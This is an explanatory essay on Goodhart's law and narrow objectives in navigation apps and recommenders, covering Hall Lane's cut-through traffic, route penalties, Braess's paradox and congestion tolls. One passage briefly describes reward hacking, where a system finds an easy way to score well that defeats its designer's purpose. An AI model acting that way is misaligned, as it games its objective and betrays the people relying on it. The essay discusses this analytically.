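# Goodhart's law in navigation and recommendation systems: the costs a narrow objective leaves out

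## What it means to optimise a proxy, and how costs get left out

A navigation app that looks for the fastest route uses a map divided into short stretches of road, each with an estimated driving time. It adds up the times and shows the driver the route with the smallest total. If a stretch runs past a primary school, the total includes any delay from drop-off traffic but takes no other account of the school or the children crossing the road, even though the app may label the school on the map.

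Many systems in daily use pick whatever scores best on one measurable quantity. People who write about the resulting harm usually cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. People now apply the name much more broadly than they did in 1975, including to some cases that it fits badly.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

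Goodhart's law began as a remark by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, about his own failed equation. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him around 1970 to find out whether the demand for money in Britain followed incomes and interest rates predictably. On past data it did, both for a narrow measure of money (M1) and for a broad one (£M3) that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation for broad money had broken down. Goodhart's explanation is that the new rules led banks to compete for deposits, at rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it. The relation for M1 held. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years,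 and the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. It said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). The footnote describes a measure that stops working when policymakers use it for control, and does not address harm to third parties.

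The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results. The more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes between students. She took the law from a book chapter Keith Hoskin had published the year before. She also went further than Goodhart, writing that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

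The psychologist Donald T. Campbell had already made both points in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to evaluate government programmes, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (2011). It proposes two "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Where police departments had to show a high share of solved crimes, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people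 they placed in work, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Those job-seekers would lose out even if the placement figure were accurate, and they are the closest parallel in the early texts to the children on the school street.

### Objectives, proxies and the costs outside them

The *objective* is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximise or minimise. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and the *optimiser* is the part of the system that searches for the option scoring best on the objective. In the navigation app, the objective is travel time, a proxy for a good journey, and the optimiser is the route search. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice. *Collateral cost* is a wider term for any harm that comes from pursuing the objective but is not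 counted in it, whoever bears it. Someone who loses a night's sleep to a video feed and a resident whose street fills with other people's cars both bear collateral costs, but only the resident's is an externality.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how much damage can result from leaving a cost out of an objective. In its example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption. Similarly, a navigation system that counts only travel time will choose a route past a school over one that avoids it to save five seconds, because its objective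 assigns no cost to passing the school.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, turned that indifference into a number. In their basic set-up a learning agent finishes its task, and other agents then have to act in the world it leaves behind. Leaving aside a discount for later rewards, the agent's total is

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the expected value to the others of the state it leaves).

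When α₂ is zero, the agent gains nothing from others' success and the formula reduces to an ordinary objective. In the simulated workshop, such an agent has no reason to return a shared tool to the toolshed once it no longer needs it. Raising α₂ gives it a reason, but someone still has to decide how to combine the others' interests. The formula can use their average or only the outcome for whoever ends up worst off. With an average, a benefit to one person can cancel out an injury to another. Amodei and colleagues had made the related point that side effects matter only if they harm someone, so there is no reason to avoid one that everyone likes.

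### Route finders and ranking models

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) explains route finding for computer-science teachers. The map becomes a network of junctions joined by road segments. Each segment has a number called its cost, and the cost of a path is the sum over its segments. Dijkstra's algorithm records the lowest total found so far from the starting point to each junction. It then takes the unvisited junction *u* with the lowest total and checks each segment leading out of it. For each neighbour *v*, *d*(*v*) becomes the smaller of *d*(*v*) and *d*(*u*) + *c*(*uv*), where *d* is the running total and *c* is the cost of the segment, so the total for *v* changes only if going through *u* lowers it. To allow for traffic, each fixed cost is replaced by the time the segment will take when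 the car reaches it. The method still works provided that a car entering a segment later never leaves it sooner. At any given moment, then, the search uses only one number per segment. If the school street takes 40 seconds and the main road 45, the algorithm picks the school street. If a 30-second penalty is added to the school street, the same algorithm picks the main road.

A ranking model starts from a list of candidates, such as posts, videos or products. For each one, it predicts how likely a particular user is to take actions such as clicking, commenting or watching to the end. Companies call these actions *engagement*, and the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its *label*. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that staff chose, adds up the results and sorts the list by the total. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10.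 A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.48, so it ranks higher. A comment thanking the author counts the same as one insulting him, unless someone adds a term to distinguish them.

The two designs have enough in common that *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) treats Google Maps and Waze as recommenders alongside Facebook, YouTube and Amazon. Companies also test changes to these systems in the same way, using A/B tests, in which they split users at random into two groups, give each group a different version and compare the results. This isolates the effect of a change well as long as one group's behaviour does not affect the other's, but Pappalardo and colleagues point out that in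 a social system it usually does. A driver with the old version of an app still sits in the traffic that the new version has redirected, so the comparison can misjudge the new version's effect. The test also leaves out residents who don't use the app, because they are in neither group.

### Three failures under one name

Sometimes the proxy diverges from what the user wants. For example, readers click on headlines that promise more than the articles deliver, so a model trained on clicks ranks similar headlines higher. Clicks then rise while readers grow less satisfied. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how ranking affects the content being ranked, says such failures arise when optimisation pressure on a proxy "weakens its alignment with the underlying objective". The pressure can also come from outside the system. In *CHASE*, the ranking model stays fixed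 while outside agents modify the content they submit to it, much as the Texarkana contractors changed their teaching while the test stayed the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that there is always some gap, because the objective a system learns from is at best a proxy for the real goal. Other researchers have divided the failure into four variants and proved theorems about when it does damage.

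A system can also harm other people while serving its user faithfully. The driver wanted to arrive sooner and did, because the app minimised travel time. The proxy matched the driver's goal, but the route brought noise and danger to people on the school street, who had never asked for one. Bellenguez and colleagues find that students who list the parties with a stake in a navigation app often stop at its users. The researchers' own list also includes local residents, who want quiet, safe and unpolluted streets, and the public authorities that set transport policy. An objective based only on users' needs will leave out the interests of these other parties too.

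Users can also harm one another, even when no bystander is affected, if each makes the choice that is best for himself but the choices together leave everyone worse off. A spectator who stands up at a football match sees better, but if the whole crowd stands, nobody sees better than before and everyone's legs ache. Similarly, a driver who takes a short cut considers the minutes of his own trip but ignores the seconds he adds to the trips of everyone behind him.

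Knowing more about what each user wants does not fully solve this problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulated people choosing places to visit with and without a recommender. A standard recommender left 39.7% of them worse off and 43.8% better off. An "oracle" that ranked places with full knowledge of people's preferences still left 27.8% worse off and 53.4% better off. The paper attributes the remaining harm to the oracle ignoring both congestion and the place each person would have chosen unaided. Congestion therefore explains only part of the harm, and the result is milder than the football crowd's because more people gained than lost.

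In the school street and football crowd examples, the measure still tracks what each person wanted, so neither is a case of Goodhart's law as Goodhart stated it. Writers still call such cases Goodhart-style, which is partly justified because they also involve a strong search on one number and damage in whatever that number omits. The label also depends on whose wishes the proxy is supposed to represent. Travel time is a good proxy for what the driver wants, but a rough one for a city council that wants streets to work for everybody. Once an app optimises travel time hard enough, it fails as a proxy for the council's aims in exactly Goodhart's sense.

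The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes. A better measure of reader satisfaction may fix the headline problem, but a better measure of driver satisfaction would not help the school and could send more cars past it. Amodei and colleagues similarly list side effects separately from "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose.

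### Costs that somebody already knew about

Most research on side effects concerns harm that nobody foresaw. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar start from the fact that every model of the world leaves something out, so a machine acting on one may cause "unexpected, undesirable consequences". Sociologists studied the subject earlier, and in 1936 Robert Merton set out why people fail to anticipate the results of their own actions. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists among his explanations ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests", meaning a wish for the immediate result so strong that people do not look past it. Merton wrote of "unanticipated" results, but later writers, and eventually Merton too, conflated this with "unintended", which obscures the important case of results that people fully anticipate but do not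 intend.

Most of the harms that matter here, in navigation, food delivery, video, social feeds and health care, arose because the objective had no term for something that somebody already knew and had often written down. In navigation, for example, maps show where schools are, and planners publish a grade for each road based on the traffic they mean it to carry, from motorway down to residential street.

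The hardest part of the side-effects problem is identifying the costs, and this one is already known. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer who expects a robot might break a vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but that a room contains too many such hazards to list. When a known cost still carries no penalty, the reason must be something other than ignorance. There may be no agreed way to weigh seconds of driving against the safety of a crossing. Another body may hold the information: Bellenguez and colleagues observe that a route finder could take account of local authorities' decisions only if its makers worked with those authorities and found a way to bring in their data. Or the company may have no reason to act, because the harm falls on others and a version of the app that routes drivers away from the school will show longer trips and lose the A/B test.

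## Navigation apps and through traffic on small streets

Hall Lane is a country road near Interstate 84 in Newtown, Connecticut. About a dozen people live on it, and according to The Newtown Bee's *Hall Lane Residents Feel Traffic Pressure From 84 Backups*, it is only 10 to 13.5 feet wide, so two cars going in opposite directions cannot always pass. When the interstate backs up, Google Maps and Waze suggest the lane as a detour. This creates *cut-through traffic*, meaning drivers who use a local street only to get somewhere else.

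### What happened on Hall Lane

In *You Can Get There From Here*, in Communications of the ACM, Newtown's police chief, David Kullgren, says the lane typically carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day, most of them local. Whenever an accident or other delay held up the interstate, the apps sent 600 drivers down the lane, including lorries with 50-foot trailers and full-sized coaches. At least three heavy vehicles grounded there and had to be towed.

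The town's own counts are higher. Police monitored the lane for a week in July, and The Newtown Bee's *Hall Lane To Get Signage, Possible One-Way* reports 1,100 vehicle trips on Tuesday, when an accident backed up the interstate. The other weekdays ranged from 300 trips on Monday to 554 on Friday, while Saturday had 155 and Sunday only 67. Only the weekend counts are close to the chief's typical day. Excluding Tuesday, weekdays averaged about 440 trips, so ordinary rush hours, not just emergencies, seem to have added traffic. In a letter to the newspaper, *Decision On Hall Lane Prudent And Timely But Not Without Issues*, a neighbour, Richard English, describes a constant stream of vehicles turning into the lane from about 4 p.m., when a nearby junction with Main Street jams.

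The Tuesday of the count was apparently 18 July 2023, the subject of The Newtown Bee's *What Happened With Traffic On Tuesday?*. At about two in the morning, a lorry left the interstate and rolled down an embankment. The clean-up closed one eastbound lane, and the delays lasted 12 hours. Drivers first filled Church Hill Road, part of US Route 6, and later arrivals took earlier exits to avoid the queue. In the afternoon, the rear of a coach grounded where Hall Lane meets Hanover Road, and two police officers directed traffic around it until a heavy wrecker winched it free. Soon afterwards, an articulated lorry needed police help to get round a tight turn on nearby Currituck Road. The newspaper reports that the coach driver was trying back roads to avoid the delay, but not whether an app had suggested them.

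The town first put up signs, then in February 2024 temporarily made part of the lane one-way. Some residents had opposed this. One man said that cars can only go down the steep part of the lane in snow or ice, so a one-way rule in the wrong direction could trap his parents at home. By May the chief was reporting less traffic there, according to Baranovic's *Police Commission Addresses Crosswalk Safety, Hall Lane Updates*. The chief later told Communications of the ACM that the change had not yet caused problems on the neighbouring small streets. English had predicted that it would, because the apps would find other routes. Neither man gave traffic counts for those streets. Since March 2026 the state has also been lengthening the motorway's climbing lane for lorries and building a new acceleration lane at Exit 9, according to CTDOT's *I-84 Climbing Lane Extension on I-84 in Newtown* (2026).

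### Road classes and the 2011 diversion plan

In the American version of the planners' grading, interstates and other expressways carry long-distance traffic at high speed. Principal and minor arterials connect towns and districts. Major and minor collectors link side streets to the arterials, and local roads give access to homes. A road's grade, or *road class*, affects how it copes with extra traffic. Mitch Bolinsky, a state legislator for Newtown, points out that the state's main roads have better foundations than the lanes and have no parked cars.

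A normal trip moves up through the road classes and then back down. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, compares two routes that Google Maps suggested in Fremont, California. The first goes from a local road to a collector, an arterial and an interstate, then back down through the same classes. The second leaves the interstate partway, uses two arterials and a collector, and rejoins the same interstate. A program could use the map alone to recognise this temporary move to smaller roads. Cabannes writes that before the apps, drivers mostly followed direction signs, which followed the city's traffic plan.

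Connecticut had such a plan for days when the interstate closed. The Council of Governments of the Central Naugatuck Valley (COGCNV) devised a set of diversion routes in 2011, which another regional council, NVCOG, publishes. Each stretch of motorway between exits has its own sheet. On COGCNV's *Newtown I-84 EB Diversion Plan Exit 9 to 10* (2014), eastbound cars leave at Exit 9, follow Route 25 and then US 6, and rejoin at Exit 10. Lorries stay on Route 25 for longer, turn onto Mile Hill Road and rejoin at Exit 11. The westbound sheet, COGCNV's *Newtown I-84 WB Diversion Plan Exit 10 to 9* (2014), also has separate routes for cars and lorries. None of these routes uses Hall Lane. Kullgren says the plan's principle was to keep diverted traffic on state roads.

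The apps sent traffic down the lane anyway. Kullgren thinks the fix is simple, because the state could supply the plan to the companies: "You don't have to reinvent the wheel, it's all there." Google, which also owns Waze, did not answer questions from Communications of the ACM. Each sheet of the plan is a map with written directions, so a company would need it in a form its software can read, along with a signal that a diversion is in force. The current versions, on CTDOT's *Traffic Incident Management* page, are for officials to use in emergency closures of less than three days, so they would not cover an ordinary weekday at 4 p.m. Bolinsky wants the state transport department to act as go-between, because 169 municipalities each sending their own preferences would be an unreasonable burden. His bill to keep navigation apps from directing heavy traffic onto local roads died in June 2025,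 according to BillTrack50's *HB05071* (2025).

The plan also has a drawback. On the day the coach got stuck, Routes 25 and 6 were jammed too, so sending every diverted driver along them would have spared Hall Lane but made those queues longer.

### How an app scores a route

Whether the route search picks Hall Lane depends on the cost that the app gives each segment. In a simple version,

cost of a segment = predicted driving time + penalties.

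Navigation apps predict travel time from traffic data. A penalty adds seconds or minutes to a route's predicted time to account for something the prediction leaves out. Without a penalty, an app tends to favor empty roads regardless of why they are empty. During the 2017 Los Angeles wildfires, some apps directed drivers into danger zones because the roads there were clear.

Google's paper *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares predicted travel time with two other ways of scoring roads for drivers worldwide. It measures accuracy as the share of test trips on which the best-scoring route exactly matched the one the driver took. Travel time alone achieved 38.9%, and adding manually designed penalties raised this to 42.8%. A score learned from drivers' behaviour reached 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the version with penalties. Google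 applied the learned score in Google Maps.

The third method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers what people seem to want from what they do. Training starts with a guess at how much drivers like or dislike each road feature. The program computes which routes drivers would take if the guess were right and compares them with the routes they did take. It then raises the score of roads that drivers used more than predicted, lowers the score of those they used less, and repeats. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. So Google's system already had an input close to the planners' road class, and drivers' choices determined how that input affected the score.

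The learned score protects residents only when their interests happen to match drivers' tastes. It will steer traffic away from narrow, steep lanes if most drivers dislike them, but not if most will put up with such a lane to save four minutes. Residents influence the score only through their own trips. The trips in the data also come from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many were presumably following its suggestions, so the system learns partly from routes that Google had already recommended.

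Jane Macfarlane, who directs a smart-cities research centre at Berkeley, gives a technical reason why keeping traffic off small roads is harder than it sounds. Routing algorithms run while people drive, she says, and "can't do a whole lot of thinking". This objection is weaker against a fixed penalty for using local roads than against more elaborate rules. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a system that computes a score for each link in the road network once, in advance, and stores it in a database for a fast search to use later. The penalty could be included in that score without slowing the search.

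Her colleague Ismaeel Babur says an app would ideally know whether a driver has a reason to be on a street, such as living or delivering there, but routing by purpose is "a much harder problem". A penalty partly avoids this problem. Every route to a destination on Hall Lane includes the penalty, so it hardly affects the choice of a driver going there. It mainly changes the routes of drivers who could go another way.

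Google has since shown that it can depart from each driver's fastest route. Google Maps added an option for fuel-efficient routes in 2021. In 2026 Google Research described an experiment in ten American cities that diverted a small share of trips to spread out traffic, aiming to raise speeds and cut emissions across each city. Protecting small streets was not one of its aims, and spreading traffic could help or harm them, depending on which roads it uses. Google would not say whether it had told the cities or the drivers, according to an SFGate report reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Macfarlane, speaking before the experiment became public, knew of no change to the routing systems to deal with streets like Hall Lane.

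### A worked example of a penalty

Take some invented numbers. A blocked motorway leaves 600 drivers with a choice between a main road, which takes 31 minutes, and a lane, which takes 27. An app that counts only time sends them all down the lane. Each driver saves 4 minutes, and together they save 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. (This assumes that 600 extra cars do not slow the lane down, which is generous to the app.)

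To keep through traffic out of the lane, the app needs to add a penalty of more than 4 minutes. With a 5-minute penalty, the lane scores 27 + 5 = 32 and the main road scores 31, so the app picks the main road. If the queue grows and the main road takes 45 minutes, the lane still scores 32, so the app sends drivers down it again.

| Main road | Lane | Lane's score with a 5-minute penalty | App's choice | Penalty needed to keep the lane clear | Time lost by keeping 600 drivers off the lane |
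|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 min | 27 min | 32 | main road | more than 4 min | 40 hours |
| 36 min | 27 min | 32 | lane | more than 9 min | 90 hours |
| 45 min | 27 min | 32 | lane | more than 18 min | 180 hours |

The fixed penalty works when the delay is mild but fails after a serious crash, when the most drivers are looking for another route. A percentage penalty has the same weakness. If the app counts each minute on the lane as a minute and a half, the lane scores 40.5, which keeps drivers off it in the second row but not in the third.

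Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the penalty represents. If 5 minutes of drivers' time accurately reflects the harm one passing car does to the residents, then the app is right to use the lane in the third row, because each driver gains 18 minutes and does the residents harm equivalent to 5. But the harm per vehicle is not constant. Residents may not notice a few extra cars an hour, while several hundred can stop them getting out of their driveways. A coach that grounds on a slope blocks the road for everyone, including the drivers behind it.

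A better penalty would therefore rise with the number of vehicles and depend on their size. Suppose the app adds 3 seconds to the lane's score for every car it has sent there in the past hour. If the main road is 4 minutes slower than the lane, the app stops sending cars down the lane after 80 in an hour, and if it is 18 minutes slower, the limit is 360. The lane still gets more traffic on bad days, but not all 600. The rule works less well if several companies apply it separately, since each can count only the cars it sends itself. The diversion plan needs no such calculation because it names the permitted roads and gives lorries their own route, which amounts to an infinite penalty on every other road.

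### Evidence from other places

Nobody knows how many other streets have the same problem as Hall Lane. In the widest survey, *Traffic jam by GPS* (2024), Schade, Savino and colleagues looked for news reports of trouble that navigation technology had caused in residential areas. They ran three searches in a news database, screened the first 1,000 results of each and added 52 articles from looser searches. Of these 3,052 articles, 333 were relevant. Removing duplicates, opinion columns and general overviews left 90, published between 2010 and 2023. Two researchers developed the categories on a tenth of the material, and one of them then coded the rest.

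Traffic problems appear in 69 of the 90 articles and safety problems in 35, with some articles counted under both. Congestion is the most common complaint, in 34 articles, followed by heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads, in 21. Sixteen articles mention drivers breaking traffic laws, and 13 describe daily inconveniences, such as residents stuck in their driveways. Among the safety problems, 14 articles report worries about risk, 11 report damage to roads, vehicles or property, 9 report accidents and 8 report pollution.

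The counts show what kinds of harm people complain about, but not how often each kind occurs. A lorry wedged in a village street is probably more likely to be reported than a street that gains 50 cars a day, or one that loses traffic because an app sent it elsewhere. The search terms were in English, and 79 of the articles come from Britain or the United States. The articles also rely on residents and officials to identify the cause, and a resident may blame Waze for extra traffic that comes from a new housing estate.

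Traffic counts avoid the selection problem, but it is still hard to identify causes from them. Cabannes used data from a detector in the road surface to study traffic leaving Interstate 210 at an exit in Arcadia, near Los Angeles. The typical flow during weekday peak hours in March tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between the first halves of 2014 and 2015, peak-hour travel times rose by 20% on parallel routes over ordinary roads but hardly changed on the motorway. One would expect this pattern if apps were moving drivers onto the side roads, and Cabannes calls apps the "likely" cause.

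But a road detector only counts vehicles passing one point. Its count includes both drivers who leave the motorway to avoid a queue and rejoin it later and drivers who are going home. Building work or a new employer near the exit could also raise the count. To measure cut-through traffic directly, researchers need the path of each vehicle, and Cabannes could not get enough of this data for an overall assessment. Google has this kind of data, since it trained its route-preference model on drivers' trips.

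Baxter Street in Los Angeles, one of the steepest in the city, is a better-known case with thinner evidence. Segarra (2018), in *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes*, reports that residents blamed Google Maps and Waze for more cars and more crashes, as drivers lost traction on the hill despite warning signs. The report gives no before-and-after figures and relies on what residents told other news outlets. One resident said that someone had asked Waze to drop the street from its short cuts, and that the company had refused because this would mean "changing the algorithm of the app in a weird way". If that account is accurate, Waze's reason is hard to reconcile with the route-cost formula, where the company would only need to give that street a higher number. A company might still reasonably worry that thousands of similar requests would follow.

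### Public roads open to everyone

Defenders of the apps can reply that Hall Lane is a public road and that the apps only show strangers the short cuts local people have always used. A reader responding to English's letter called the dispute a case of "Not In My Back Yard" and suspected that people who complain about the apps also use them.

The reply is partly persuasive. Drivers do save time, and they save the most on the days when traffic on the lane is worst. People also live on the main roads. Under Baranovic's article about the improvement on Hall Lane, another reader asked where to complain about through traffic on Main Street and Church Hill Road. Someone living on either street could fairly ask why they should have to take the cars that Hall Lane's residents don't want, just because of how a planner graded the roads.

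Navigation apps increased the number of people who use a short cut at once. Short cuts had stayed usable partly because few people knew about them. A *Washington Post* article that Schade and colleagues cite describes short cuts that "used to spread by word of mouth" becoming "permanent routes" after Waze sent drivers there during roadworks. Drivers' right to use a street does not oblige a company to recommend it to hundreds of strangers in the same afternoon. A legal route can still be a bad one, for example if it takes a coach over a hill the coach cannot clear.

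Towns can change the rules for their own roads, as Newtown did, and the apps will then follow the new map. But a one-way sign restricts everybody, including the couple on the icy slope, and not only drivers avoiding the interstate. A penalty in the route search would mostly affect those drivers, but only the companies can add one.

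## What happens to a whole city when most drivers take the fastest route

A penalty that keeps 600 drivers off a lane sends them onto other roads, where they lengthen the queues. So whether fastest-route advice is good for a city depends on all drivers' choices combined. Traffic engineers worked out decades before navigation apps existed that every driver can be on the fastest route available and still arrive later than if the same traffic were split some other way.

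### User equilibrium and system optimum

In 1952 the English mathematician John Glen Wardrop proposed two principles for how traffic might divide between routes. Under the first, called *user equilibrium*, all the routes that people use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can save time by switching route alone. Under the second, called the *system optimum*, traffic divides so that the average journey time is as short as possible.

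*Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives an example with 30 drivers and two roads. One road takes 50 minutes however many people use it. The other takes 45 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it. If only two drivers use the second road, it takes 47 minutes, so they save three minutes each and the other 28 lose nothing. But any of the other 28 could save time by switching, so drivers switch until there are five on the second road. It then takes 50 minutes too, and nobody saves any time.

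The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In this example it is 1,500 ÷ 1,494, or about 1.004, so selfish choices add only about 0.4% to total travel time. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can never exceed 4/3 if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with the number of cars. Travel times on real roads climb much more steeply as the roads fill up, and the ratio has no upper limit if the climb can be arbitrarily steep.

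Real drivers do not reach user equilibrium exactly, because they misjudge travel times and ignore small savings. Suppose the 30 drivers switch roads only to save more than two minutes. Boyles and colleagues show that any number from three to seven can then settle on the second road. An app with live travel times would move that number towards five. Going from seven to five saves 14 minutes in total, but going from three to five adds 6. Better information can therefore reduce or increase total travel time, depending on how drivers were split between the roads before, which is one reason simulations of real cities disagree.

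### Braess's free link

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make everyone's trip longer. In a common classroom version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to Finish through either A or B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The road from A to Finish is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 cars use each narrow road and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

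Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver who reaches A can skip the 45-minute wide road by crossing to B and taking the second narrow road, which takes at most 40 minutes even if all 4,000 drivers use it. For the same reason, nobody starts on the wide road to B. Everyone drives Start–A–B–Finish, and the journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to either of the old routes, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

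The drivers could agree to ignore the link and return to 65 minutes, but the first one to break the agreement would get home in about 40. A navigation app that looks for each driver's fastest route would correctly recommend the link to every driver, no matter how many others were already using it.

The system optimum does use the link, but sparingly:

| Pattern | Drivers on the link | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
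|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | none | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| Link open, each driver takes the fastest route | 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |
| Link open, lowest total time | 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |

The price of anarchy with the link open is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24. The optimum in the table is hard to get drivers to accept because it gives 500 of them a journey 22.5 minutes shorter than everyone else's, and the others take slightly longer than they did before the city built the link.

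### A toll for delaying other people

Economists' usual remedy is to charge each driver for the delay he causes to others, which they call marginal-cost pricing. If *x* cars use a road and the travel time is *t*(*x*), one more car lengthens everyone's trip by *t*′(*x*), the slope of the travel-time curve. The toll, measured in minutes, is

*x* × *t*′(*x*).

On the narrow roads, each extra car adds a hundredth of a minute to every other car's trip. At the system optimum, 2,250 cars use each narrow road, so the toll on each is worth 22.5 minutes. For drivers who value their time at 20 cents a minute, that is $4.50. Someone who takes the link drives for 45 minutes and pays two tolls worth a combined 45 minutes, for a total of 90. Everyone else drives for 67.5 minutes and pays one toll worth 22.5 minutes, also for a total of 90. Nobody can gain by switching routes, so the system optimum has become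 a user equilibrium.

Before any refund, though, drivers are worse off than they were in the 80-minute jam, because they save about 15 minutes on average but pay tolls worth about 25 minutes of their time. They are better off only if the city refunds the tolls or spends the money on something they value.

The toll on the link itself is zero because cars there do not slow each other down. That is correct if delay is the only harm. But if the link is a residential street, the 500 drivers who use it at the optimum pay nothing for the noise, the danger to people crossing or the wear on a surface built for light traffic. Quiet streets usually have little congestion, so a toll based on delay is lowest where residents would notice an extra car most. The system optimum also leaves out these harms, since it minimises only drivers' total travel time.

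If each car on the link harms residents by the equivalent of *h* minutes of driving time, the best number of cars on it falls from 500 to 500 − 100*h*. At one minute of harm per car it is 400, and at five minutes or more the link should stay empty. The harm to residents changes the result this much because the link saves drivers little time even with 500 cars on it, about 21 hours in total across 4,000 people.

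A charge can cover more than delay. *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice* (Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week test in Swiss urban areas of a charge for congestion, climate damage, accidents and the health effects of pollution and physical activity. The researchers gave GPS-tracked participants a budget and deducted an amount for each trip based on the time, place and means of transport. The charges significantly reduced these costs, mainly because people drove less and used other means of transport instead, which a change in route advice alone could not have achieved.

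An app or a self-driving car could also count the delay in its route choice without charging anyone. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated this for self-driving cars in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. Each car learned to minimise

(its own travel time) + β × (the delay it causes to all other vehicles).

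The researchers found how much each car delayed others by rerunning the day's traffic without it. In Ingolstadt, when 40% of the cars were self-driving and β was zero, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%. With the delay term, the rise was 1.1%, about a third smaller, and the self-driving cars had shorter trips as well. A larger β could help human drivers further, but it made the self-driving cars and the system as a whole slower. The only harm to other road users that the term counted was lost time.

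### Early simulations for and against the apps

In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), a paper from Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues simulated traffic on three parallel routes through Pasadena, Interstate 210 and an ordinary main road on either side of it. With no app users, as in about 2005, most drivers stayed on the motorway even when it was much slower. As more drivers used apps, traffic moved onto the main roads. When about 17% of drivers used them, all three routes took equally long, as in Wardrop's first principle. The researchers note that the main roads have traffic lights and stop signs, handle traffic less efficiently than a motorway and were never designed for this flow.

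As a remedy, Bayen proposed that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported the proposal and noted that it would need competing companies to work together.

Navigation apps did better in other models. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, a 2022 review, describes one that used Waze and other data from Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. Drivers who kept to their usual routes had journeys up to 7% longer than under either selfish or altruistic routing. Nearly all the benefit in that model therefore came from giving drivers information, and it was unclear whether asking them to be altruistic added anything.

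Google's simulation of Salt Lake City was also favourable. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that the app saved its users an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. For users whose route it changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic and expected larger savings once congestion returned. A single driver would plausibly gain more by avoiding a longer queue, but a larger saving for the whole city is less certain because the alternative routes fill up too. The reported savings are averages for the app's users, so they do not measure the effects on other drivers or on people living along the new routes.

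Some later work suggests that the benefits depend on the *adoption rate*, the share of drivers who follow an app's route. In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Fremont, California. Some drivers changed route as conditions changed, and the rest kept to the fastest route they knew. Traffic flowed better when 30–60% of drivers changed route. They also modeled congestion like an infectious disease that spreads from road to road until the roads recover. By that measure, the best adoption rate was 40%.

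Fremont is also one of the places where people complained. Butler Eagle's *Going the wrong way?* shows a sign that the city put up because digital maps had sent drivers onto neighbourhood streets. Particular streets can evidently have problems even when the rate suits the road network as a whole.

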